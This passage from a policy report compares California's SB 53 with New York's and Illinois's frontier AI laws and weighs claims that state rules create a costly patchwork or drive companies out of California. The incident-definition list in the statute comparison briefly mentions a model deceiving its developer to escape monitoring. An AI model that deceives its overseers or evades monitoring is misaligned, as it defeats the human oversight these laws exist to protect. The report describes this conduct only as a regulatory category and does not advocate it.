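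A year earlier OpenAI had predicted that SB 1047 would make engineers leave California, and Lehane still feared that liability rules might push small developers out. The patchwork argument is different. If three states regulate every developer that does business there, a company in Austin bears the same cost as one in San Francisco and California loses nothing to Texas. The argument is therefore mainly a version of the national-lead claim. It has four steps:

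1. States will pass different laws on frontier AI.
2. Each difference makes compliance more expensive.
3. The cost falls hardest on small companies, or slows the whole country down.
4. A single federal rule would therefore be better.

Londono (2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*. *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls fragmented regulation "a tax on experimentation".

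### Duties that add up and duties that conflict

In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), economist Patrick McLaughlin compares what he calls a "50-state tollbooth problem" to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where a ship paid every toll in full. The comparison fits state laws that each cost about as much to comply with as the last, but some add much less. For example, a developer that has written a safety document for one state can send the same document to the next for almost nothing.

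Two laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, as they would if one state required developers to publish the results of testing their models for biological weapons risks and another prohibited it. Other differences merely add duties, and a company can satisfy all the laws by doing more. For example, if one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within three, a company can obey both laws by reporting to both states within three days.

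Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year assessing its models' risks and publishing the results for one state. Two more states then pass disclosure laws. If they accept the same documents, each new law costs the company another $200,000 for local lawyers, filing and fees. If all three states require their own tests and formats and reject each other's, the company has to do the work three times. The table also covers a case where one of the three states requires a $2 million audit. Its figures are in millions of dollars a year.

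| Laws in the three states | Cost of three state laws | Cost of one national law with the same duties | Cost of the patchwork itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical disclosure | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Near-identical disclosure, plus an audit in one state | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Incompatible tests and formats | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Complying with three near-identical laws would cost the company 8% more than complying with one, while three incompatible laws would cost three times as much as one, or $15 million. Even 50 near-identical laws would cost slightly less than that, at $14.8 million. If two laws contradicted each other, $15 million would be too low, because the company would have to build separate versions of its product or stop serving one of the states.

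The audit adds $2 million to the cost of compliance, and it would add the same amount under a national law. Companies may reasonably object to that cost, but their objection is to a strict rule, whether state or federal.

The example's most favorable assumption for state laws is that regulators interpret the same wording the same way. If officials in three states disagreed about when a risk is "material", identical statutes could gradually come to require different things in each state.

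### Why counts of AI bills say little

To support its warning, OpenAI wrote that states might enact "some subset of the 1,000" AI bills before their legislatures that year. Dunne (2026) reports in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

Very few of these bills dealt with frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified bills in California, New York and Michigan as the three most significant state bills on frontier AI risks after SB 1047. Two of them became law that year, little more than 1% of the AI laws that states enacted. Center Forward's (2026) survey of state laws describes SB 53 alongside narrower Californian measures on the use of AI. Other measures cover chatbots that talk to children or software that makes decisions about workers. A bill on deepfakes increases the number of state AI bills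 without raising the cost of publishing a safety framework.

The count is more relevant to companies that sell AI products. A start-up that offers hiring software in 20 states may face several different laws and have no legal department to read them, and a developer like OpenAI has to obey state chatbot laws too. This is a reasonable argument for national rules on hiring software and chatbots, but a weak one against SB 53, which does not cover the start-up.

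### What the three frontier laws require

By the autumn of 2026 three states had frontier AI laws, but only California's was in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, but its largest duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No developer has yet had to comply with two of these laws at once, so the wording of the statutes is the best evidence of what the patchwork will cost.

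The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
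| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Four kinds | Same four | Same four |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
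| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The definitions matter most for cost, because they decide which models a company has to study and what it has to look for. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the Californian and New York definitions of catastrophic risk identical, and Illinois repeats them. The four kinds of critical safety incident are also the same:

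- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe

A developer can also use most of the same documents in every state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the New York and California laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York's wording is slightly stricter than Illinois's, since it requires a description "in detail" of how a developer handles each subject, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. A company that writes for New York should satisfy Illinois too.

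The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Although it favours free markets, it considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for more detailed rules to keep up.

### How New York came to copy California

In August 2025, OpenAI had good reason to expect laws to vary by state. New York's legislature had already passed a version of the RAISE Act that differed from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the New York bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, whatever their revenue. It also covered some smaller models derived from large ones. An article in Lawfare adds that the bill would have required developers to have "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable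 risks of disaster, a duty closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law but kept several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other governments adopt Californian rules.

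Illinois then based its law on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Dunne thinks the three states may have coordinated their laws. More states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The fear of a patchwork may have encouraged this convergence, because a governor can easily answer that complaint by copying another state's definitions. If so, OpenAI's warning was useful even though the patchwork has mostly not developed.

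### What still differs

A developer can obey all three laws despite their remaining differences. All three states set the same 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, and a developer can meet the ordinary deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours. For most national developers, the New York and Illinois laws will therefore in practice shorten California's 15-day deadline to 72 hours. The drawback is that a company knows less about an incident after three days than after two weeks, but both newer laws let developers amend their reports later.

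The audit requirement is the largest difference. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. A developer could use one audit nationwide, because no other state prohibits it or demands a different one. California's 2026 audit laws could change that if the state later required its own kind of auditor.

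Registration is a smaller burden but a more typical example of a patchwork. New York and Illinois each prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. These duties do little to make models safer, and companies have to repeat them in each state.

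Fines also add up, because from 2028 a large developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework will violate all three laws. It could be fined up to $3 million across the three states for a first violation and up to $7 million for a later one. A single national law modelled on New York's would limit these fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that the three "substantially harmonized" laws amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, since the first emphasises the shared definitions and the second emphasises the audit. On cost, though, the three laws look much closer to the second row of the worked example than to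 the third.

The differences could grow because the New York office may write its own rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The safety standards and shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November 2026 would also go further than any of the three laws. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) presents them as a model for other states. If those states do not follow, California will again be much stricter than its neighbours. An emergency shutdown order from Sacramento could also interrupt a service that people use in every state, a problem that disclosure laws do not raise.

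Some of the duplication would be easy to remove. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If other states accepted a report filed in New York, developers would avoid much of the repeated filing without action by Congress.

### Who would pay

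A common claim is that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, describes it as part of President Trump's case against state laws. OpenAI made the same point, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

The frontier laws already exempt nearly all such teams. A start-up that has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under any of them. A start-up that has trained such a model but earns less than $500 million has only the lighter duties. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

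The burden is heaviest, relative to revenue, for a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold. In the worked example, three laws with one audit would cost $7.4 million, or about 1.5% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.07% for one earning $10 billion. But the patchwork itself accounts for only $400,000 of that cost, less than 0.1% of the smaller developer's revenue.

The exemption might not last. *California SB 53* (2025) states that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". If states responded at different times and in different ways, small developers would have a much stronger complaint than they do now.

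OpenAI's own proposal would have done little for start-ups. A company without a European business or a relationship with a federal agency would have found it harder to use the alternative route than OpenAI, which had both.

Lehane also argued that Chinese companies would gain, because they were unlikely to obey American state laws while their American competitors struggled with inconsistent standards. The New York law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state, so it covers a Chinese developer with customers there, although the state might find it hard to enforce. Chinese companies that do no business in the United States would ignore a federal law too. Their advantage comes from American regulation in general. A patchwork adds to it only by raising American companies' costs further, and these three laws are similar enough that the increase is small.

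### One large state or many different ones?

Some critics object that a few large states are writing the rules for everyone. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York want to "impose their will on the rest of the country". People often make this complaint together with the one about a patchwork, but the two conflict, because if every developer follows California's rules nationwide, a company in Texas faces a single standard.

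Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with the European Union's privacy law, because that is simpler than running separate systems. If they do, the economic objection to a patchwork loses most of its force. A democratic objection remains, since Texas voters don't elect California's legislators. A federal law would address that objection better than any agreement among states.

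### Attempts to displace state laws

A federal rule is better for companies than state rules only if it is clear, lasting and no more burdensome. The first major attempt at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Dunne reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

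President Trump then tried to achieve much of the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. He also told the Attorney General to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, including by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, an argument Andreessen Horowitz had made against SB 1047.

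According to Dunne, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their legislation but did not stop the frontier laws. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were regulating AI more. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

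SB 53 has survived so far. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says it immediately became "a top target in Washington". But according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*, the main court fight has been over Colorado's law. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

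The states have also prepared for a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let a state agency accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, though New York still requires copies of them, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits. These clauses offer part of what OpenAI requested in 2025, but developers must meet the federal standard rather than just sign an agreement, and the clauses do not mention the European code.

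### Would federal rules be lighter?

The most detailed House proposal for preemption is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. SB 53 requires no such audits, and Illinois will require one a year.

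If each audit cost $2 million, as in the worked example, two audits would bring the cost of this single federal law to $9 million, compared with $7.4 million for the three state laws. Companies might still prefer the federal law because it would be more predictable or would prevent stricter state laws. But the predictability would be temporary unless Congress extended the suspension, because the states could regulate again after three years.

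The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In Dunne's reading, CAISI would license the independent organisations that audit developers, and the system would be stricter than the European one, which often lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. A safety group quoted in Roll Call objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether the federal rules were strict enough to justify giving up the state ones.

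OpenAI's position had changed too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a plan the company published that year for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. In 2025 the company had wanted California to accept other arrangements in place of the state's own requirements. Now it proposed those requirements as the national standard, which suggests that it no longer found their content very burdensome and mainly wanted one set of rules with one enforcer.

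Federal officials have meanwhile restricted model releases without a new statute. In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

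SB 53 gives California no power to delay or withdraw a model. For a company competing to launch first, losing its best models for 19 days is probably worse than several years of publishing safety reports. The federal arrangement also leaves the state laws in place, so developers now have to deal with both.

The Lawfare article on the RAISE Act, however, defends state laws, arguing that if they fail, the likely result is "worse law or no law at all". The vote on the moratorium suggests no law, since Republicans offered no federal safety rules in exchange, but the Obernolte and Trahan draft shows that some members of Congress are willing to write them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect the Democrats' gains in the November midterms to end the patchwork but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Companies that ask Congress for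 one rule may therefore get a stricter one than California's.

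## Earlier California laws that were predicted to drive technology companies away

Predictions that California laws would drive technology companies away have a mixed record. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Lofgren that legislators hear warnings of an exodus whenever California passes rules to protect the public, and that such predictions had "consistently proven false". He gave the state's 2018 privacy law as an example, and no visible exodus followed it. But the state's rules on testing driverless cars led Uber to move its test fleet to Arizona in 2016. Uber and Lyft also threatened to suspend service over a law on gig workers, but were exempted from it in 2020 before it became clear whether they would follow through.

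Any such record also leaves out the laws that never passed. LAist's *Lessons from business relocations in California* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce warned of a "business and resident exodus" when it opposed tax increases in 2022 and a wealth tax a year later. None of these proposals became law, so nobody can check whether the warnings were right. If legislators tend to drop the bills that would do the most damage, judging such predictions only by the laws that passed will make them look less accurate than they were.

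### The privacy law of 2018

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It began as a ballot initiative by Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. In June 2018 the legislature unanimously passed its own version in exchange for Mactaggart withdrawing the initiative, and the law took effect on 1 January 2020.

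Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had each given $200,000 to fight the privacy initiative, according to Rosenhall's *Facebook—Even as it Apologizes for Scandal—Funds Campaign* (2018). A vice-president of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group called it "a direct threat to California's technology leadership" and to more than 1.7 million technology workers, IVN reported in *Silicon Valley, Health Insurers Say Privacy Measure a "Direct Threat To California"* (2018). The Committee to Protect California Jobs (2018), led by TechNet, the Internet Association and the California Chamber of Commerce, said the measure "disconnects California" and would cut residents off from convenient services.

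Wiener's example is a weak test of the relocation claim. Neither statement predicts that companies would leave. Both are closer to the non-release claim, since they describe a California where the internet works differently than it does elsewhere. They were also about the initiative, not the law that replaced it. The committee objected, for example, that people could sue without proving harm, but the final law let consumers sue only over data breaches.

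*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019), a study for the state's Attorney General, gives the best-known estimate of the law's cost. It put the initial cost of compliance at about $55 billion, or 1.8% of the state's annual output. TechNet responded that the study showed the potential for "a significant negative impact on the California economy".

Roland-Holst and colleagues called the figure "back of the envelope" and described it as an upper bound. They assumed that 75% of all businesses in California would have to comply, and that each would spend from $50,000, for those with fewer than 20 employees, to $2 million, for those with more than 500. Elsewhere in the study, 75% corresponds to about 570,000 businesses, fewer than 10,000 of which had more than 500 employees. At $50,000 or more each, the other 560,000 account for at least $28 billion,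 or half the total. But the costs came from a survey of companies with more than 500 employees, and only about 15,600 businesses had enough revenue for the law to cover them on that basis alone. The law covered smaller businesses only if they handled a lot of personal data or earned most of their revenue by selling it.

It also expected the law to put Californian companies at only a small competitive disadvantage. Small local businesses rarely compete with companies in other states, and large companies' rivals usually sell in California too, so the law covers them as well. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) likewise describes state privacy laws in general as applying to companies that do business in a state or target its residents. Critics of the law included out-of-state companies when they added up its costs. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* estimated that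 the CCPA would cost $78 billion a year, with $32 billion (41%) falling on businesses outside California. The total is open to doubt, but if the split is roughly right, a company could not avoid the cost by moving to another state.

### What the privacy law did to companies

*The cost of privacy* (Gupta, McGowan and Ongena, 2023) compared Californian banks with banks in other states and found that the law added $880,000 a quarter to the average bank's expenses. It also compared mortgages from the same lenders in counties on either side of the state border. Interest rates in California rose by 0.048 percentage points, which added $4,350 to the lifetime cost of the average mortgage. Banks cut their mortgage lending in the state by 3.4% compared with lenders that do not take deposits. Companies kept selling in California but charged more and sold slightly less, which is a mild version of what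 the non-release claim predicts.

*Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2022) examined a field closer to AI, voice assistants. It covered 15,642 companies with products for devices such as Amazon's Alexa. After the California Consumer Privacy Act, these companies' return on assets fell by 1.59% compared with others in their industries, and by up to 2.87% for those with few customers. Companies with many customers could rely on their own data, while small ones had to buy it from others, which the law made harder. The study compared companies with and without voice products, not companies inside and outside California. Its results support the claim that the law hurt small companies that depend on data, but the law gave those companies no obvious reason to move.

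There is also some evidence that the law discouraged innovation. Klausing and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and Data Processing Innovation*, found that American companies filed fewer patents on data processing after the law, including patents on ways to protect privacy. The remaining patenting became more concentrated in places with an established technology sector, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the law had driven the industry out of places like Silicon Valley.

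For investment, the best comparison is with Europe. Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman studied the GDPR in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* and found a 19.2% relative fall in European financing rounds that had American investors but no European ones, in industries that depend on data. This counts against the argument that a law covering everyone who sells in a market gives nobody a reason to go elsewhere, because the GDPR also covers American companies with European customers. A likely reason for the fall is that a young company sells mostly at home, so a European start-up has to comply for nearly all its customers and an American one for only a few.

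The same could happen to a Californian start-up whose first customers are local. It is less of a concern for frontier developers, which sell nationally from the start. In 2023, after the privacy law had taken effect, Bay Area start-ups still raised more than half of the world's funding for AI start-ups. The industry had not left California, though the state's share of investment might have been higher without the law.

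Many companies applied California's rules everywhere. Canayaz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 60% of companies said they gave customers outside the state the same privacy rights. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found that a large portion of websites showed the required opt-out links in every state studied, and suggested that the law might have become a national standard in practice. But many websites still did not comply at all, which would also help explain why few companies moved.

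Two other events make the law's effects hard to isolate. Companies with European customers had already spent money complying with the GDPR, and 83% of them expected to reuse some of that work for California. The pandemic began within weeks of the law taking effect and changed where people worked for reasons unrelated to privacy.

### Driverless cars and Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. It argued that the rules did not apply to its cars, and people had seen some of them run red lights, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*. The Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registration of 16 cars. The next day Uber put them on trucks bound for Arizona, Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California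 demands permit*.

Arizona registered self-driving cars like any others and required no special permit. Galvan (2016), in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, noted that Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been advertising the state on social media as an alternative just before Uber announced the move. Etehad (2016), in *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, quoted Ducey's complaint that California "puts the brakes on innovation" and reported that some experts feared the dispute could damage California's future as a centre for the technology.

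Uber could have complied with little effort or expense. The department said it could issue a permit in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016), and 20 companies, including Google and Tesla, already followed the rules. Permit holders did have to report data from their tests, which Uber may have wanted to avoid. But it probably moved mainly because it had taken a public position and could easily keep to it by going to Arizona. People who predict relocation usually assume that companies weigh the burden of complying against the burden of leaving. Both were small in this case, and Uber may have decided based on pride or legal strategy instead.

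Uber obtained a Californian permit in March 2017, less than three months after its cars had left the state. On 18 March 2018 one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days later, and the company closed its programme there in May. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora. Uber had therefore lost the use of the state with the lightest rules within 15 months, because of the kind of accident that stricter rules are meant to prevent. California's permit might not have prevented the crash, since it did not guarantee that a car or its safety driver would perform well.

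The experts who feared for California's future were mostly wrong about where companies would be based. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Amazon's Zoox is in nearby Foster City. The experts were more accurate about where the technology would first reach customers. Waymo was already testing in Arizona when Uber arrived, and it opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years later, and most Californians could not use the service in the meantime.

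California's rules can still restrict these companies. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In response, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. The ban applied to Waymo's cars on Californian freeways, so Waymo could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to Phoenix.

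### Uber, Lyft and AB 5

AB 5, which took effect in January 2020, made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Drivers who counted as employees would be entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay and other benefits. California's Attorney General and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for ignoring the law. On 10 August a judge ordered the companies to reclassify their drivers within ten days, according to Proskauer (2020).

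Lyft said it would suspend service in the state at 11:59 p.m. on 20 August because it could not "overhaul our business model and operations in ten days" (KUZZ's *Court Grants Stay on Rideshare Rules*). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said his company might also stop temporarily (Good Morning America's *Appeals court grants stay for Uber and Lyft to continue operations*). The court gave both companies more time on the afternoon of 20 August (Abril, 2020, *Lyft plans to suspend California rides at midnight, barring a court decision*).

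Lorena Gonzalez, who wrote AB 5 as a member of the Assembly, accused the companies of "scare tactics" (ABA Journal's *Uber and Lyft avoid shutdown after court delays injunction*). The timing supports her, because a shutdown would have shown Californians what they might lose eleven weeks before they voted on Proposition 22, a measure to keep drivers as contractors. Lyft used its announcement to ask people to support the measure.

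The threat was still believable in the short term. Nobody can hire tens of thousands of drivers in ten days, and the pandemic had already cut demand for rides, so a few weeks without service would have cost the companies less than usual. A permanent exit is much harder to believe, because California was probably Lyft's largest market. APH Networks' *Uber and Lyft actually aren't halting operations in California, after court ruling* reports that Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies had by then put $110 million toward supporting Proposition 22. They must have expected AB 5 to cost them more than that combined, and expected to stay in California long enough to recover the money.

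Voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. The companies kept operating without having to reclassify their drivers under AB 5. They had predicted what they would do if the law applied to them, and then made sure that it did not. Their prediction was therefore not shown to be false, contrary to what Wiener's general claim would suggest.

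### How often businesses leave California

Economists have studied company departures from California for two decades and have mostly found them rare. In 2007 the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) reported that relocation to other states accounted for only 1.6% of the jobs California lost, and relocation into the state for only 1% of the jobs it gained. The net loss was about 11,000 jobs a year in an economy of 18 million jobs. Nearly all changes in employment came from businesses opening, closing, growing or shrinking where they were.

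*Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006* (Kolko 2010) found that relocation mattered even less in California than in most other states, partly because most Californian businesses are far from a state border. That reason applies less to software companies than to warehouses. Another PPIC study found that information services move more readily than most industries, but they moved into California as well as out, so the net effect was still small.

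Headquarters have become more mobile since then. In *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?*, Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025, corrected July 2026) calculated that the state lost a net 1,250 headquarters, or 2.3% of the total, between 2011 and 2021. Annual departures rose from about 240 in 2011 to more than 400 in 2021, while arrivals fell from almost 230 to just under 200. The moves led to a net loss of about 83,200 jobs, or 3.6% of all headquarters jobs. Over the same decade, entrepreneurs founded 23,800 headquarters in the state, 19 for each one lost on net, though new headquarters start small.

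Ohanian and Vranich were more pessimistic in the Hoover Institution working paper *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers*. They counted 352 departures between 2018 and 2021, including 153 in 2021 alone, and blamed taxes, regulation, litigation, and labour and energy costs. They suspected, correctly, that they had missed many small companies. Bohn and colleagues found 400 departures in 2021, more than twice as many, but these were less than 1% of the state's 53,000 headquarters.

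The two groups agree more about why headquarters leave California than about the scale of the departures. Bohn and colleagues found that departing headquarters tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. They also found that California's burden had hardly changed over the decade, while most other states had reduced theirs. So regulation in general probably affects where companies put their headquarters, but the rise in departures is poor evidence that any particular new California law drove companies away.

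### What departing companies said and left behind

Opponents of SB 1047 often pointed to famous companies that had moved to Texas. The table uses employment figures that LAist collected in 2024.

| Company | Announced | Main reason it gave | What stayed in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2020 | A more flexible policy on where staff work | 6,900 office workers, compared with 2,500 in Texas |
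| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 2020 | Lower costs and recruitment | About 3,600 workers, compared with 3,700 in Texas |
| Tesla | 2021 | A crowded factory and expensive housing | 47,000 workers in 2022; a new engineering headquarters in 2023 |
| SpaceX | 2024 | A state law on pupils' gender identity | Not yet clear in 2024 |
| Chevron | 2024 | Being in the centre of the energy industry | 2,000 workers, two refineries and oil fields |

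None of these companies gave a law about its own products as the main reason for moving, though executives don't always give their real reasons. Elon Musk had fought with Californian officials over pandemic closures before he moved Tesla, and he called the law on pupils "the final straw" when he announced SpaceX's move, so several grievances may have added up. A new AI law could add to a company's grievances even if it were not expensive to comply with.

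In several cases the headquarters moved but the engineers largely stayed. Bohn and colleagues found more broadly that companies that moved their headquarters did not seem to cut other California jobs more than companies that stayed. Moving a headquarters also saves less tax than people often assume. Brian Uhler of the state's Legislative Analyst's Office told LAist that California taxes a multinational company according to its share of sales in the state. The corporate tax, like the privacy law, therefore depends mostly on where a company's customers are.

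### When a threat to leave is credible

A company has a real reason to leave a state if the law regulates what it does there rather than what it sells there, the activity is easy to move, and another state offers an exemption. All three were true of Uber's test cars: California regulated driving on its own roads, the cars could be moved by truck, and Arizona offered an exemption. But Uber had no such reason to move its San Francisco offices, because office workers did not need a testing permit.

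An exemption in another state does little for a company if California's law applies to any business with customers in California. The company can then comply, stop serving California, or try to change the law. Most companies complied with the privacy law, while Uber and Lyft threatened to stop serving California but got the law changed instead. Such threats are most useful while someone can still grant an exemption, which is a reason to give less weight to warnings made just before a vote or a governor's decision.

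| Rules | What the duty depends on | How easily the activity moves | Exemption elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Having Californian customers | Easily, but with little benefit | None for Californians' data |
| Driverless testing | Driving on Californian roads | Very easily | Arizona |
| AB 5 | Drivers working in California | Not at all | None, until voters created one |
| SB 1047 | Disputed: doing business in California or developing models there | Computers easily, researchers less so | Every other state in 2024 |
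| SB 53 | Probably doing business in California | As for SB 1047 | Most states, but not New York or Illinois from 2027 |

As Wiener read it, SB 1047 resembled the privacy law, while on Andreessen Horowitz's reading, the bill's duties before training resembled the rules for test cars. To escape those duties, however, a laboratory would have had to move its researchers, which Oracle and Tesla mostly did not do when they moved their headquarters.

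SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model was the part of the bill most like AB 5. A court could have ordered a developer to stop offering its main product at short notice, just as a judge gave Uber and Lyft ten days to change their business. The developer might then credibly threaten to switch off its service in California while it appealed or lobbied for an exemption. A threat to leave permanently would be much less credible, for the same reason that Lyft could not easily abandon its largest market.

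SB 53 gives companies much less reason to leave, because it mainly requires disclosure and its costs should be modest. Even the privacy law, which covered every customer's data, cost the average Californian bank about $3.5 million a year. That is small compared with $500 million in revenue, the level at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. SB 53's whistleblower rules probably depend more on where employees work, so a company could escape some of them by moving its safety staff, but that would be a strange reason to move a research team.

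A departure cannot be ruled out entirely, because in 2016 Uber moved its 16 cars to avoid a permit it could have had within days. An AI executive might also leave to make a point, especially if another governor publicly welcomed the company, but a frontier laboratory would have far more to move. The emergency shutdown power Newsom proposed in November 2026 would give companies a stronger reason to threaten to withdraw, because it would let the state stop a product instead of only asking for documents about it.

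## Investment, jobs and company location since SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the data since then are the first test of its opponents' predictions. California's share of American venture capital has risen to a record. Much of the rise came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the state's other start-ups have at least kept pace with those elsewhere. Given these figures, it is very unlikely that many AI companies have left the state, but a few could easily have left without a noticeable effect on the data.

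### Venture capital

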